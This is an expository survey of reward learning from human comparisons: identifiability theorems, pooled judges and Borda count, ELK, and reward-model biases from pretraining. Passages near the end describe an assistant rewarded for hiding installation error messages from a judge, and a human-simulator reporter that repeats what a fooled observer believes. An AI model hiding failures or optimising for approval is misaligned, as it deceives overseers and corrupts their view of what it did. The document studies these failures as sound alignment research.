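Even judges who make no mistakes can reveal how strongly they prefer one result to another, if they compare gambles. Someone who prefers an even chance of the good and bad results to the safe result shows that the good result is worth more than 10, given the other two values. Skalse and colleagues' results for all these kinds of data are below.

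| What judges compare | How they answer | What stays open | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Logistic rule | Rewards of impossible steps | 3.8 |
| Complete courses of events | Logistic rule | Rewards of unreachable steps, potential shaping with equal $\Phi$ at all starting states | 3.9 |
| Fragments | No mistakes | Rewards of impossible steps, the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except the order of the steps and which rewards are positive, zero or negative | 3.10 |
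| Complete courses of events | No mistakes | At least everything left open by logistic answers, and the scale | 3.11 |
| Gambles over complete courses of events | No mistakes | Rewards of unreachable steps, the same potential shaping, and the scale | 3.12 |

The range in Theorem 3.10 depends on which trade-offs the environment contains. If a judge is indifferent between doing a good deed twice and doing a better deed once, this determines the ratio of the two rewards. In an environment where only one step matters, comparisons can't determine that ratio.

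Percentages can therefore distinguish objectives even in ordinary cases, where the objectives agree on the verdict. Take Scott Alexander's two components of happiness, satisfaction with life and positive emotion. Suppose one person is ahead of another by 2 points of satisfaction and 1 of emotion, so she is happier on either component. If only satisfaction counts, with a weight of 1, the logistic rule predicts that 88% of judges will call her happier. If only emotion counts, with the same weight, it predicts 73%.

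It would be a mistake to rely heavily on this result, because it depends on the exact form of the judges' errors, as Skalse and colleagues themselves stress. If a judge picked the worse option 10% of the time, however large the difference between the options, the judge's choices would show only how the options rank. Percentages that come from disagreement between judges, rather than from each judge's uncertainty, may not measure strength of preference either.

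### Use in a new environment

Moral judgements are often about acts whose results the judge doesn't know. Suppose that judges consider driving home drunk, which in their environment leads to a crash 1% of the time, and that their answers show an expected reward of −10 for it. If $h$ is the reward for driving drunk and getting home safely, and $c$ is the reward for driving drunk and crashing, the data show only that

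$$0.99h + 0.01c = -10.$$

One solution is $h = 0$ and $c = -1000$, so that only the crash is bad. Another is $h = c = -10$, so that driving drunk is equally bad whatever happens. On icy roads, where the chance of a crash is 10%, the expected reward is −100 under the first solution and −10 under the second. A stranger solution is $h = -16.7$ and $c = 650$, which still gives drunk driving −10 on ordinary roads but gives it +50 on ice.

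Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Suppose the data reveal only the expected reward of each action. If an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, its expected reward there could be any number, because for each number some reward function fits the data perfectly and gives the action that expected reward. The theorem covers demonstrations of behaviour as well as verdicts of this kind. Asking judges about both ordinary and icy roads would solve the problem in this example, because their answers would give two equations for $h$ and $c$.

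The conclusion holds only if the reward can vary with the result of an action. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, drunk driving has a single reward of −10, which can't be redistributed between safe arrivals and crashes. Some researchers define rewards this way for convenience. In ethics, this assumes that the result makes no moral difference once we know the act and the circumstances, and a tester might want to find out whether that is true.

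If the judges can see how each course of events ends, their comparisons reveal $h$ and $c$ separately, which avoids this problem. Potential shaping also stays harmless, because it never changes which policies are best in any environment. Masks remain a problem. If the new environment makes a formerly impossible step possible, the comparisons contain no information about its reward.

### Judges who assess decisions

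All of these results assume that judges compare the rewards in the behaviour they are shown. Knox and colleagues argue that people often judge how good the decisions were instead. In one of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall and another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The sum of rewards so far is higher for the first car, because it hasn't hit the wall yet.

Knox and colleagues propose that people choose by regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total reward available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest available after taking action $a$ there. The regret of a sequence adds up how much each action gave away:

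$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

A sequence in which every action was the best one has a regret of 0. The proposed model applies the logistic function to the difference in regret between two sequences and predicts that judges will tend to choose the one with less regret.

They prove that unlimited comparisons made this way identify a reward function with exactly the same best policies as the true one, whether or not the judges make mistakes. Comparisons of summed rewards can fail to do this when judges make no mistakes, and also when tasks can vary in length but the sequences in each comparison are equally long. For example, an agent might get −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it +1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal forever, but the results of comparisons between sequences of equal length stay the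 same. The number of steps plays the same role as the number of people in the welfare example. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem in Theorem 3.8 by letting judges compare fragments of different lengths.

The regret result applies only to the best policies in the environment where judges made the comparisons. In the gamble above, a judge who goes by regret and makes no mistakes gives the same answers whether the good result is worth 11 or 1,000, because the risky action is right either way. If the chance of the good result falls from 50% to 10%, the risky action is right only if that result is worth more than 90, which we can't determine from the judge's earlier answers.

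Knox and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare routes in a delivery game that rewarded reaching the destination and penalised rough roads and running into sheep. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than summed reward did, and reward functions fitted using regret led to better policies. This is decent evidence for the regret model in the game, where a good route is easy to recognise. The model assumes that people can recognise the best decision, and it is less clear that they can do so in a moral dilemma.

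Suppose judges condemn a drunk driver who got home safely, purely because of the risk he took. A reward model that fits their judgements with summed rewards has to penalize something in an uneventful drive, probably the act of driving drunk. The judges will then seem to care about drunk driving in itself, and the penalty won't change when the risk does.

### Recovering several objectives at once

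A judge weighing several things, such as welfare and rights, may find that each option is better on one of them, but a standard comparison forces a choice. Drago and colleagues let judges give four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. In their model, each option has a score for each of $d$ objectives. The sum of the differences between the two options' scores makes a clear preference more likely, and the spread of those differences makes "incomparable" more likely.

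If the scores are linear in known features and the comparisons vary enough, unlimited answers determine the sum of the objectives exactly. With two objectives, they also determine each one, except for which is which and a scale factor for how sharply they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

For example, suppose one option beats another by 3 points on welfare and ties on rights and fairness, so the differences are $(3, 0, 0)$. Their sum is 3, and their squared deviations from the mean are 4, 1 and 1. If the option instead wins on welfare and rights but loses on fairness, with differences $(2, 2, -1)$, the sum is again 3 and the squared deviations are 1, 1 and 4. The model gives each answer the same probability in both cases, and a single rotation of the three scores turns one pattern into the other without changing the predictions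 for any other pair. So unlimited answers can't show whether the judge saw a conflict between objectives in this case.

This may partly reflect the model, which measures conflict only by the spread of the differences. Drago and colleagues conjecture that having four possible answers limits how many objectives anyone can recover, but they haven't proved it. The sum is enough to find the policy that maximises it, but a developer who later wants to give rights more weight would need judgements about each objective separately.

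### How many comparisons it takes

Theorems that assume unlimited data treat a rare case as fully covered, because even one comparison in a thousand comes up infinitely often. With finite data, rarity matters a great deal. Suppose again that judges choose by total welfare and that one comparison in 1,000 is the hard case from the welfare example, while all the others are between groups of ten. The average-welfare model is right on the hard case 26.9% of the time instead of 73.1%, which lowers its overall accuracy by $(73.1 - 26.9)/1000$, or the 0.05 percentage points mentioned earlier. On 10,000 held-out comparisons, that is about five fewer correct answers. If the accuracy is around 73%, its standard error on a test set of that size is 0.44 percentage points, about ten times the gap. Someone who compared the overall accuracies of two models tested on separate samples could not reliably detect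 the difference.

The hard cases themselves contain plenty of evidence. When a judge chooses the larger group, the odds in favour of total welfare over average welfare rise by a factor of $0.731/0.119 = 6.1$. When a judge chooses the smaller group, they change by a factor of $0.269/0.881 = 0.31$. Taking logarithms and averaging over the judges' choices gives

$$0.731 \times \log 6.13 + 0.269 \times \log 0.305 = 1.33 - 0.32 = 1.01.$$

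So each hard comparison provides about 1 nat of evidence on average, where 1 nat multiplies the odds by 2.72. Developers who start from even odds need $\log 20 = 3.0$ nats to reach 20 to 1. That takes about three comparisons if they choose the hard case, and about 3,000 if they sample comparisons at random.

These are averages, and three answers will often be too few to reach 20 to 1. If two of the three judges choose the larger group, the odds are only 11 to 1. With five comparisons, three judgements for the larger group give odds of 21 to 1, and the chance of getting at least three is 88%. With ten comparisons, the chance of reaching 20 to 1 is 97%. At about a dollar per judgement, ten deliberately chosen comparisons cost $10, while a random sample that contains ten hard cases costs about $10,000.

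This calculation is an easy case because total and average welfare make very different predictions. Suppose the rival to total welfare subtracts 0.2 for each person. It then predicts that 69% of judges will choose the larger group, while total welfare predicts 73.1%. Each answer to this question provides only 0.004 nats of evidence on average, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 740 answers, or 740,000 random comparisons. A pair with a more suitable difference in population would need fewer.

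General guarantees for finite data don't remove the problem. Drago and colleagues prove that if training finds the best-fitting parameters, the average gap between their model's predicted probabilities and the judges' actual ones shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. But this gap is averaged over the pairs in the data. In the welfare example, the average-welfare model is 0.001 nats from the judges by this measure, so a model guaranteed to be within 0.002 nats could have learned either objective.

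## What does the model learn when the judges disagree or are mistaken?

So far the judges have shared one objective and understood the options in front of them. Real judges disagree, and developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single score to each option. Suppose the judges see three outcomes:

| Outcome | People | Welfare of each person | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
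| A | 40 | 2 | 80 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 50 | 5 |

Sixty per cent of the judges go by total welfare, so they rank A over B over C. The other 40 per cent go by average welfare and rank B over C over A. All of them apply their rule without error.

If the judges compare only A with B, 60% choose A, and A gets the higher score, by $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. If they compare all three pairs equally often, B comes out on top:

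| Option | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

No set of scores can reproduce these percentages. If everyone prefers B to C, B's score has to be far above C's, and since A's score is close to B's, A should also beat C almost every time. The best fit puts B 0.31 above A, and A 1.24 above C. The model therefore ranks B first, A second and C third, which is an order that none of the judges hold.

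### Pooled judgements and Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general theorem about this. They assume unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often and a separate score for each option. Bradley–Terry training then puts the options in order of their Borda count, which is the average share of judges who choose an option over an alternative. The name comes from an old voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way. (Their definition also counts each option as tying with itself, which changes the averages but not their order.)

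The best-fitting scores in the example show why this happens. They predict that 42% of judges choose A over B and that 78% choose A over C. The true figure is 60% in both cases, so each prediction is wrong, but the predicted and true figures both add up to 120%. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero makes these two totals equal for every option. An option with a higher score has a higher predicted chance against each rival, so its total is also larger. Ranking the options by score is therefore the same as ranking them by how often judges chose them.

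How often judges choose an option depends on what they compare it with, so the option that comes first can change even if no judge changes their mind about A and B. If more than half of the comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, A comes first again. At exactly half, A and B tie. Adding more comparisons of B with C, an ordinary case on which every judge agrees, then puts B first.

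The model's order matches total welfare with 0.8 subtracted for each person, which gives 48 for A, 52 for B and 42 for C. A tester who noticed this could easily conclude that the judges think a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above 0.8, although none of them believes this.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that, under Borda count, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the judges who favour total welfare falsely say that C is better than B. The average win rates become 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A now comes first, and C ranks above B although every judge thinks B is better.

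### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Pooled comparisons can also hide how much is at stake for each person. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students with college admissions and asks its customers whether they want to see information about a grant for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of customers and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 points, but 80% of customers choose the replies without it, so the reward model scores those replies higher.

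If the information were worth only 2 points to the low-income students, it would do harm on average (−0.4), but everyone would make the same choices as before. No calculation on these choices can distinguish the two situations. More generally, no method using only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities (Theorem 3.4).

We saw earlier that one judge's logistic errors reveal strength of preference, but pooling many judges' answers loses most of this information. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% value an option at 1, compared with an alternative worth 0, and 30% strongly dislike the option. If the minority value it at −10, its average value is −2.3. With logistic errors, the option still wins 51% of the time and gets the higher score. Changing −10 to −1,000 barely affects this result, because the minority already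 almost never chose the option.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores follow average utility despite disagreement if people's deviations from the average behave like random noise, independent and equally spread for every option. But moral disagreements are often about particular kinds of case, such as creating people or killing one person to save several, and these disagreements don't meet that condition.

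It's also debatable whether developers should want average utility. It protects the low-income students, but it would also give a small group of fanatics a lot of influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

### Three remedies and what they cost

*Distributional preference learning* gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the welfare example, let A score 4 with probability 60% and 1 with probability 40%, while B always scores 3 and C always scores 2. Drawing a score for each option and choosing the higher one reproduces all the judges' percentages exactly. The spread in A's scores also shows which outcome the judges dispute. But the percentages would be the same if A's higher score were 40 instead of 4, so A's average score remains unknown.

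Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the method on a public dataset of chatbot replies. Half of its comparisons record which reply is more helpful and half record which is less harmful, but the models received no information about which standard applied. The researchers counted how often each model preferred a jailbroken reply over a safe one. A jailbroken reply is a harmful answer to a prompt designed to trick the chatbot.

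| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the jailbroken reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method detected the mixture. In a version that gives each reply a mean and a variance, the reply itself explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. Learning a range of scores didn't reduce jailbreaks by itself, and the version in the table was two percentage points less accurate than standard training on the same data. Jailbreaks fell when replies were ranked by a score near the bottom of their range, and this ranking didn't change that version's accuracy.

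Ranking by the low end is a sensible way to avoid replies that some people consider harmful, but it also determines whose view prevails. In the welfare example, the lowest scores are 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for A, so the ranking matches that of the 40% who go by average welfare.

Aouad and colleagues propose *the sign estimator*, which changes the loss instead. The new loss depends only on whether the option that judges chose gets the higher score, not on how large the difference is. With unlimited data, the model therefore agrees with the majority on as many comparisons as possible. In the welfare example, it ranks A over B over C, as the 60% do.

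This ranks options correctly by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, because a majority then prefers whichever option has the higher average. The grant example isn't symmetric, because a few people gain a lot and many lose a little, so the sign estimator would make the same mistake there as ordinary training. In simulations with artificial personas based on real users, where Aouad and colleagues didn't impose symmetry, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% of comparisons to 8%. It recovers only the order of the options, not the size of the differences. The error bound they prove for finite data is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

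Recording who gave each answer would let developers weight the judges individually. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyse what this adds, assuming that each judge's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that judges choose by the logistic rule. If the labels are anonymous and count equally, at most one objective reproduces the pooled percentages on every question, and there may be none. If developers can weight each judge's labels separately for every question, they can recover any objective whose score difference on every question lies between the judges' lowest and highest. These objectives include every weighted average of the judges' utilities.

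In the earlier choice between 10 people at a welfare of 5 and 20 people at 3, a judge who goes by total welfare chooses the larger group 73% of the time (a score difference of 1), and one who goes by average welfare chooses it 12% of the time (a difference of −2). Pooling their labels equally gives a rate of 42.5%, which corresponds to a score difference of −0.30. But the average of the judges' score differences is −0.5, which predicts 38%. To get 38%, developers would have to weight the first judge's labels at 42% and the second's at 58%.

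Choosing these weights requires knowing both judges' utilities and assuming that a utility difference of 1 means the same for both people. Under the logistic rule, the size of a difference is inferred from how consistently someone chooses, so this procedure treats a decisive person as having more at stake than a hesitant one, which may be false.

Someone also has to decide how much each judge should count. Wojtowicz and colleagues reply that whoever chooses the labelling pool already makes this decision in anonymous training. They show that if a system answers new questions at the rates the pooled model predicts, everyone gets the same welfare on average as if it had picked a random judge for each question and copied their answer. In the three-outcome example, A wins its two comparisons 42% and 78% of the time under the model, and 60% of the time each under random judges, so its expected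 number of wins is 1.2 either way. When the judges answer without error, a judge gains nothing from the lie about C under such a system. The lie helps only when a policy always picks the top-scoring option.

They also fitted each person's preferences in four sets of real choices. In the Moral Machine's trolley problems and in choices between chatbot replies, people's preferences differed in direction. In decisions about kidney allocation and food donations, people differed mostly in how strongly they weighed each consideration. For the chatbot replies, training on everyone's choices together produced a system that served some of the 2,387 annotators worse than choosing at random would have, judged by their own fitted preferences.

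### Reward models on contested examples

There is a little direct evidence about how reward models handle questions people disagree about. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested a widely downloaded reward model on 150 pairs of replies. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each reply, and the researchers measured how closely the model's predictions followed these estimates.

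| Kind of prompt | All pairs | Pairs from datasets not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Several correct answers | 0.57 | 0.25 |

The entries are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model did clearly worse on prompts that allow several correct answers, especially when the prompts came from unfamiliar datasets. However, only ten pairs from those datasets had a single correct answer, and the annotators were guessing how others would vote. The prompts also weren't specifically moral, so this is weak evidence about moral disagreement.

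Padmakumar and colleagues then asked a language model for ten artificial judgements of every training pair and required a larger score difference when those judgements agreed. The correlation on prompts with several correct answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Using a language model is much cheaper than asking ten people, but it works only to the extent that the model's judgements differ in the way people's do.

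### What is good and what the judge would approve

Judges who agree on an objective can still be wrong about the facts. Suppose a chatbot recommends a charity and falsely claims that the charity has saved thousands of lives. A judge who believes the claim will prefer this reply to an honest one. A reward model built on a large language model might contain information that contradicts the claim, so it could learn to score replies either by how good they are or by how much the judge would approve of them. Both rules rank replies the same way whenever the judge is right.

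*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same choice using the example of an AI system that controls the security of a vault holding a diamond. One component, the predictor, can predict what a camera in the vault will show after any sequence of actions. Some actions would tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake, so the developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal state, and people provide the training answers in situations simple enough for them to be confident.

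One possible reporter is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's information about the vault into terms people use. Another is the human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. If a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

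If the people who supply the training answers never make a mistake, the reporters have the same loss. If they make one, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake. A reward model that scores by approval has the same advantage when the judges are mistaken.

More hard cases can therefore make matters worse. A few well-chosen comparisons quickly pointed to the right answer when the question was whether judges go by total or average welfare. But suppose that 88% of judges choose a misleading reply over an honest one. A model that scores by approval can predict 88%, while a model that scores by what is good, with equally large score differences, predicts 12%. Each comparison provides an average of 1.5 nats of evidence for the approval rule, so on average two are enough to reach odds of 20 to 1. Asking more judges who believe the same falsehood only strengthens the wrong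 conclusion, so the developers need judges who know more.

Another approach is to favour the direct translator by some means other than the answers. The Alignment Research Center, the research group for which Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, then offered prizes for ideas of this kind and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals, with counterexamples. For instance, a training method could reward reporters whose answers change with what is really happening in the vault, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a reporter could pass this test by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers that a person watching the video would find plausible. This is an argument that the method could fail, but it isn't evidence that it usually would.

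Lang and colleagues analyse how a policy behaves when its reward model scores how its behaviour looks to the judge. In their example, an assistant can hide the error message from a failed installation, and whether this looks better than showing the message depends on how suspicious the judge is. Suppose the judge values an untouched computer at 0, a visible failure at −2 and a hidden failure at −5. A log with no message could mean either that the assistant attempted nothing or that it hid a failure. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they value the silent log at −0.5, which is better than an honest error message. At 50% they value it at −2.5, which is worse. The assistant therefore gets more reward for hiding errors as long as the judge puts the chance below 40%.

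Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In their second example, a program installs without printing anything, and the judge suspects the assistant skipped the installation. The assistant can prove otherwise by printing a long log the judge would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues consider the case where what happened completely determines what the judge sees. Suppose one policy has the highest learned score but isn't the best in reality, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest learned score. They prove that, compared with the truly best policy, the first policy must either make the judge overestimate its results more, or do worse in reality while making the judge underestimate its results less.

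### Values or mistakes?

In the cases above, we know from the story that the judge made a mistake, but it can be hard to tell from the judgements alone. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, starts from a claim by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that people's errors are regular enough for the best predictor of their ratings to predict the errors too. One participant gives the example of a trip to a theme park, where queues took up about 95% of the time but only about 30% of the memory.

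If every moment on a ride is worth 10 and every moment in a queue is worth −1, the day averages −0.45 when weighted by time, slightly worse than a neutral day at home, but 6.7 when weighted by memory. A judge who says the park was better may care about how each moment felt and be mistaken because they have forgotten the queues. Or they may care about having good memories and not be mistaken. A reward model would learn the same preference for theme parks either way.

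More generally, suppose the judge's choices depend on an apparent value for each option,

$$s(x) = r(x) + e(x),$$

where $r$ is what the option is really worth to the judge and $e$ is the judge's error about it. Comparisons tell us only about $s$. Any $r$ at all fits the data perfectly if we set $e = s - r$.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this kind of argument in 2018. As Lang and colleagues summarise the result, we need further assumptions to learn both people's values and how they turn those values into choices.

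Even a simple rule for making choices leaves the problem in place. The logistic rule with consistency $\beta$ gives

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_1 - r_2)\big) = \sigma\big((-\beta)\,((-r_1) - (-r_2))\big).$$

A judge who values honesty and usually picks the more honest reply makes the same choices, at the same rates, as a judge who values dishonesty and usually picks the reply they value less. A preference for simpler explanations hardly separates them either, because the two descriptions differ only in whether the judge values honesty or dishonesty and whether they usually pick the reply they value more or the one they value less.

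The second judge is implausible, so we can respond to the argument by making assumptions about how people judge. Assuming that people choose what they value more often than not is enough to rule this judge out. Lang and colleagues show that we can recover more of a judge's values under a stronger assumption, that we know what the judge believes after seeing each log. In the example above, we can infer from the judge's choices that a silent log is worth −0.5 to them, relative to an untouched computer. If we also know that they think a silent log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, then a hidden failure must be worth $-0.5/0.1 = -5$. The reward model can then penalise hidden failures, although the judge never knowingly saw one.

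Even then, the judgements leave some values undetermined. A log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant used the command that would have hidden an error. Suppose the judge values a log showing success at 6 and thinks there is a 1% chance that the assistant used the command. Success could then be worth 6 with or without the command, but it could also be worth 5 without it and 105 with it, since $0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 105 = 6$. A policy trained on the second pair of values would use the command every time. Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues describes exactly which differences in value the judgements can't settle.

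Lang and colleagues tested the correction, which takes the judge's beliefs into account, in four small simulations where ordinary training failed to find the best policy. The correction led to the best policy in three of them, although they attributed one of these successes to luck because the theory did not determine the answer.

We would rarely know a judge's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the correct beliefs leave no ambiguity about the values, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the recovered values. In the example, assuming 11% instead of 10% changes the value of a hidden failure from −5 to −4.5. But assuming 5% doubles it to −10, so a rough guess about the judge's beliefs may not be good enough. As a more direct remedy, they mention combining judgements that are easy to collect with some that are harder to collect, in which the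 judge sees everything that happened.

Showing the judge everything works for computer logs, but it may not settle a moral case. Most people reject the Repugnant Conclusion, and so prefer 10 people at a welfare of 5 to 1,000 people at 0.1. They may reject total welfare as the standard for judging outcomes, or they may accept it but be unable to imagine how much 1,000 small benefits add up to. They already know all the numbers, so there is no missing fact to show them.

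We could assume that people's values don't depend on how the options are described. Under that assumption, if judges reverse their answer when they see the same populations in a different format, one of the two answers must be a mistake, but the reversal doesn't show which. If they give the same answer in every format, they may still be making the same mistake each time.

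## When the judgements leave several objectives open, what decides which one the model learns?

A reward model trained only on judgements about groups of ten people will still give a score to a group of twenty. The judgements don't determine that score, so it depends on the design of the network, its starting weights and the way training adjusts them. These make some objectives easier to reach than others that fit the data equally well, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that the training loss doesn't constrain what a model does outside the range of its training data, so other assumptions have to.

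In the welfare example, the score is $w_T$ times total welfare plus $w_A$ times average welfare, and the judgements on groups of ten require $10w_T + w_A = 1$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much its feature differs between the two options. Between groups of ten, the total always differs by 10 times as much as the average, so every step changes $w_T$ by 10 times as much as $w_A$. If both weights start at 0, training ends at $w_T = 0.099$ and $w_A = 0.0099$. For a choice between 10 people at a welfare of 5 and 20 people at 3, this model predicts that 73% of judges will choose the larger group, the same as a model that scores by total welfare alone.

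Now suppose the developers record total welfare in hundreds, so that 50 becomes 0.5. The judgements haven't changed, but the difference in total welfare between the two groups is now only a tenth of the difference in average welfare, so training changes almost only the weight on the average. The trained model predicts that 12% of judges will choose the larger group, which matches the prediction based on average welfare alone.

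The prediction also depends on the starting weights. In the original units, it is 37% if $w_A$ starts at 0.5 instead of 0. Training on comparisons between groups of ten never changes $w_T - 10w_A$, so adding more of these comparisons can't remove the dependence on the starting weights. Comparisons that vary the population size would remove it.

A reward model built on a language model computes its score from an internal state, not from total and average welfare supplied as inputs. That state depends heavily on pretraining, the earlier training on huge amounts of text. By analogy with the choice of units, we might expect preference training to rely on distinctions that the state already represents strongly, because using them takes only a small change in the weights.

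### Same judgements, different reward models

Changing a reward model's starting weights while keeping the judgements fixed tests whether those weights affect which objective it learns. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained a small language model five times with different random seeds, which changed its initial weights and the sample of text it learned from. They then trained five reward models from each version on the same human comparisons. On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Some of these disagreements were probably between answers that were about equally good. Still, reward models from the same pretraining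 run agreed more often, which suggests that the starting weights caused some of the disagreement.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment with ten reward models that shared one frozen network and differed only in a final layer of 2,048 weights. The models still gave the same answers substantially different scores, and the differences were more than a constant offset.

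Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, instead changed how the model computes its score. They compared the usual design, which they call explicit, with an implicit one:

$$r_{\text{explicit}} = u \cdot h(x,y), \qquad r_{\text{implicit}} = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the network's internal state after reading prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $u$ is the added layer. The implicit score measures how much more likely the trained language model $\pi$ is to produce the answer than the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ was. Both designs can use the same language model, data and loss.

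The researchers trained both kinds from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on paraphrased or translated versions of familiar answers. The explicit models were usually more accurate. Raising an implicit model's score for one answer may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged, or can even lower it. For instance, a judgement in favour of "tell her the truth" might not carry over to "be honest with her". On unfamiliar subjects (mathematics and code), however, the implicit models did as well or better.

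Razin and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the explicit models, even though they couldn't produce any correct routes.

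### Words of agency and communion

Developers choose between base models that differ by much more than a random seed, and the reward models built on them can rank answers quite differently. Christian and colleagues had ten public reward models score answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing, person or concept ever. Five gave their highest score to "Unconditional love", but one gave it to "Sports bra" and another to the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

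Taken alone, the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how closely the ten models' word rankings agreed. This is weak evidence that the base model caused the differences. Three of the four models built on Google's Gemma had 27 billion parameters, while none of those built on Meta's Llama had more than 8 billion. Those three Gemma models also held the top three places among the ten on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Once Christian and colleagues took leaderboard position into account, the base model explained only a little more of the variation.

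*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, by the same group, then studied base models directly. It again used exhaustive token search, which scores every token as an answer, though some tests scored only the words on a chosen list. The 54 prompts asked for the greatest or worst thing. Half were positive, combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good"), three endings (such as "of all time") and three ways of requesting a single word. The other half used negative adjectives instead.

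To turn the scores into a measure of values, the researchers used two word lists that psychologists compiled. The first contains agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The second sorts words into five moral categories: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each model and prompt, the researchers took the median rank of the words in each category.

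When scoring words for "the greatest thing", the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The effect size, Cohen's $d$, was 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. The groups overlap a lot, since with two bell curves that far apart, a value drawn from the higher one will exceed a value drawn from the lower one only about 61% of the time. The Llama models' ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. For the Gemma models the averages were 5 and 0.

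When the prompts asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and the Llama models ranked communion words higher than the Gemma models did. This makes it unlikely that each family gives high scores to certain words whatever the question. The results for the moral headings are harder to interpret. Among the greatest things, Llama models ranked authority and fairness higher, while Gemma models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family also gave the higher ranking when the question was about the worst thing, so the difference may partly reflect how the models treat the words themselves.

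The difference between the families exists before anyone trains a reward model. The researchers looked at the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma language models gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers, and found the same pattern, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the purely pretrained ones. They also compared the instruction-tuned models across sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, using

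$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that a Gemma and a Llama model give to a token. The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would ever produce from dominating the results. In all 21 pairings "Freedom" came out above "Love", meaning that it was more of a Llama answer, and the gap mostly grew with the size of the models.

### Training on the same comparisons

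The public reward models differ in size, developer and training data, so the researchers trained their own. They started from either Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 2 2B and kept everything else the same, including the comparisons, the loss, the learning rate and the two passes through the data. One set of runs used Skywork, a collection of about 77,000 comparisons. The others used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, Unified Feedback.

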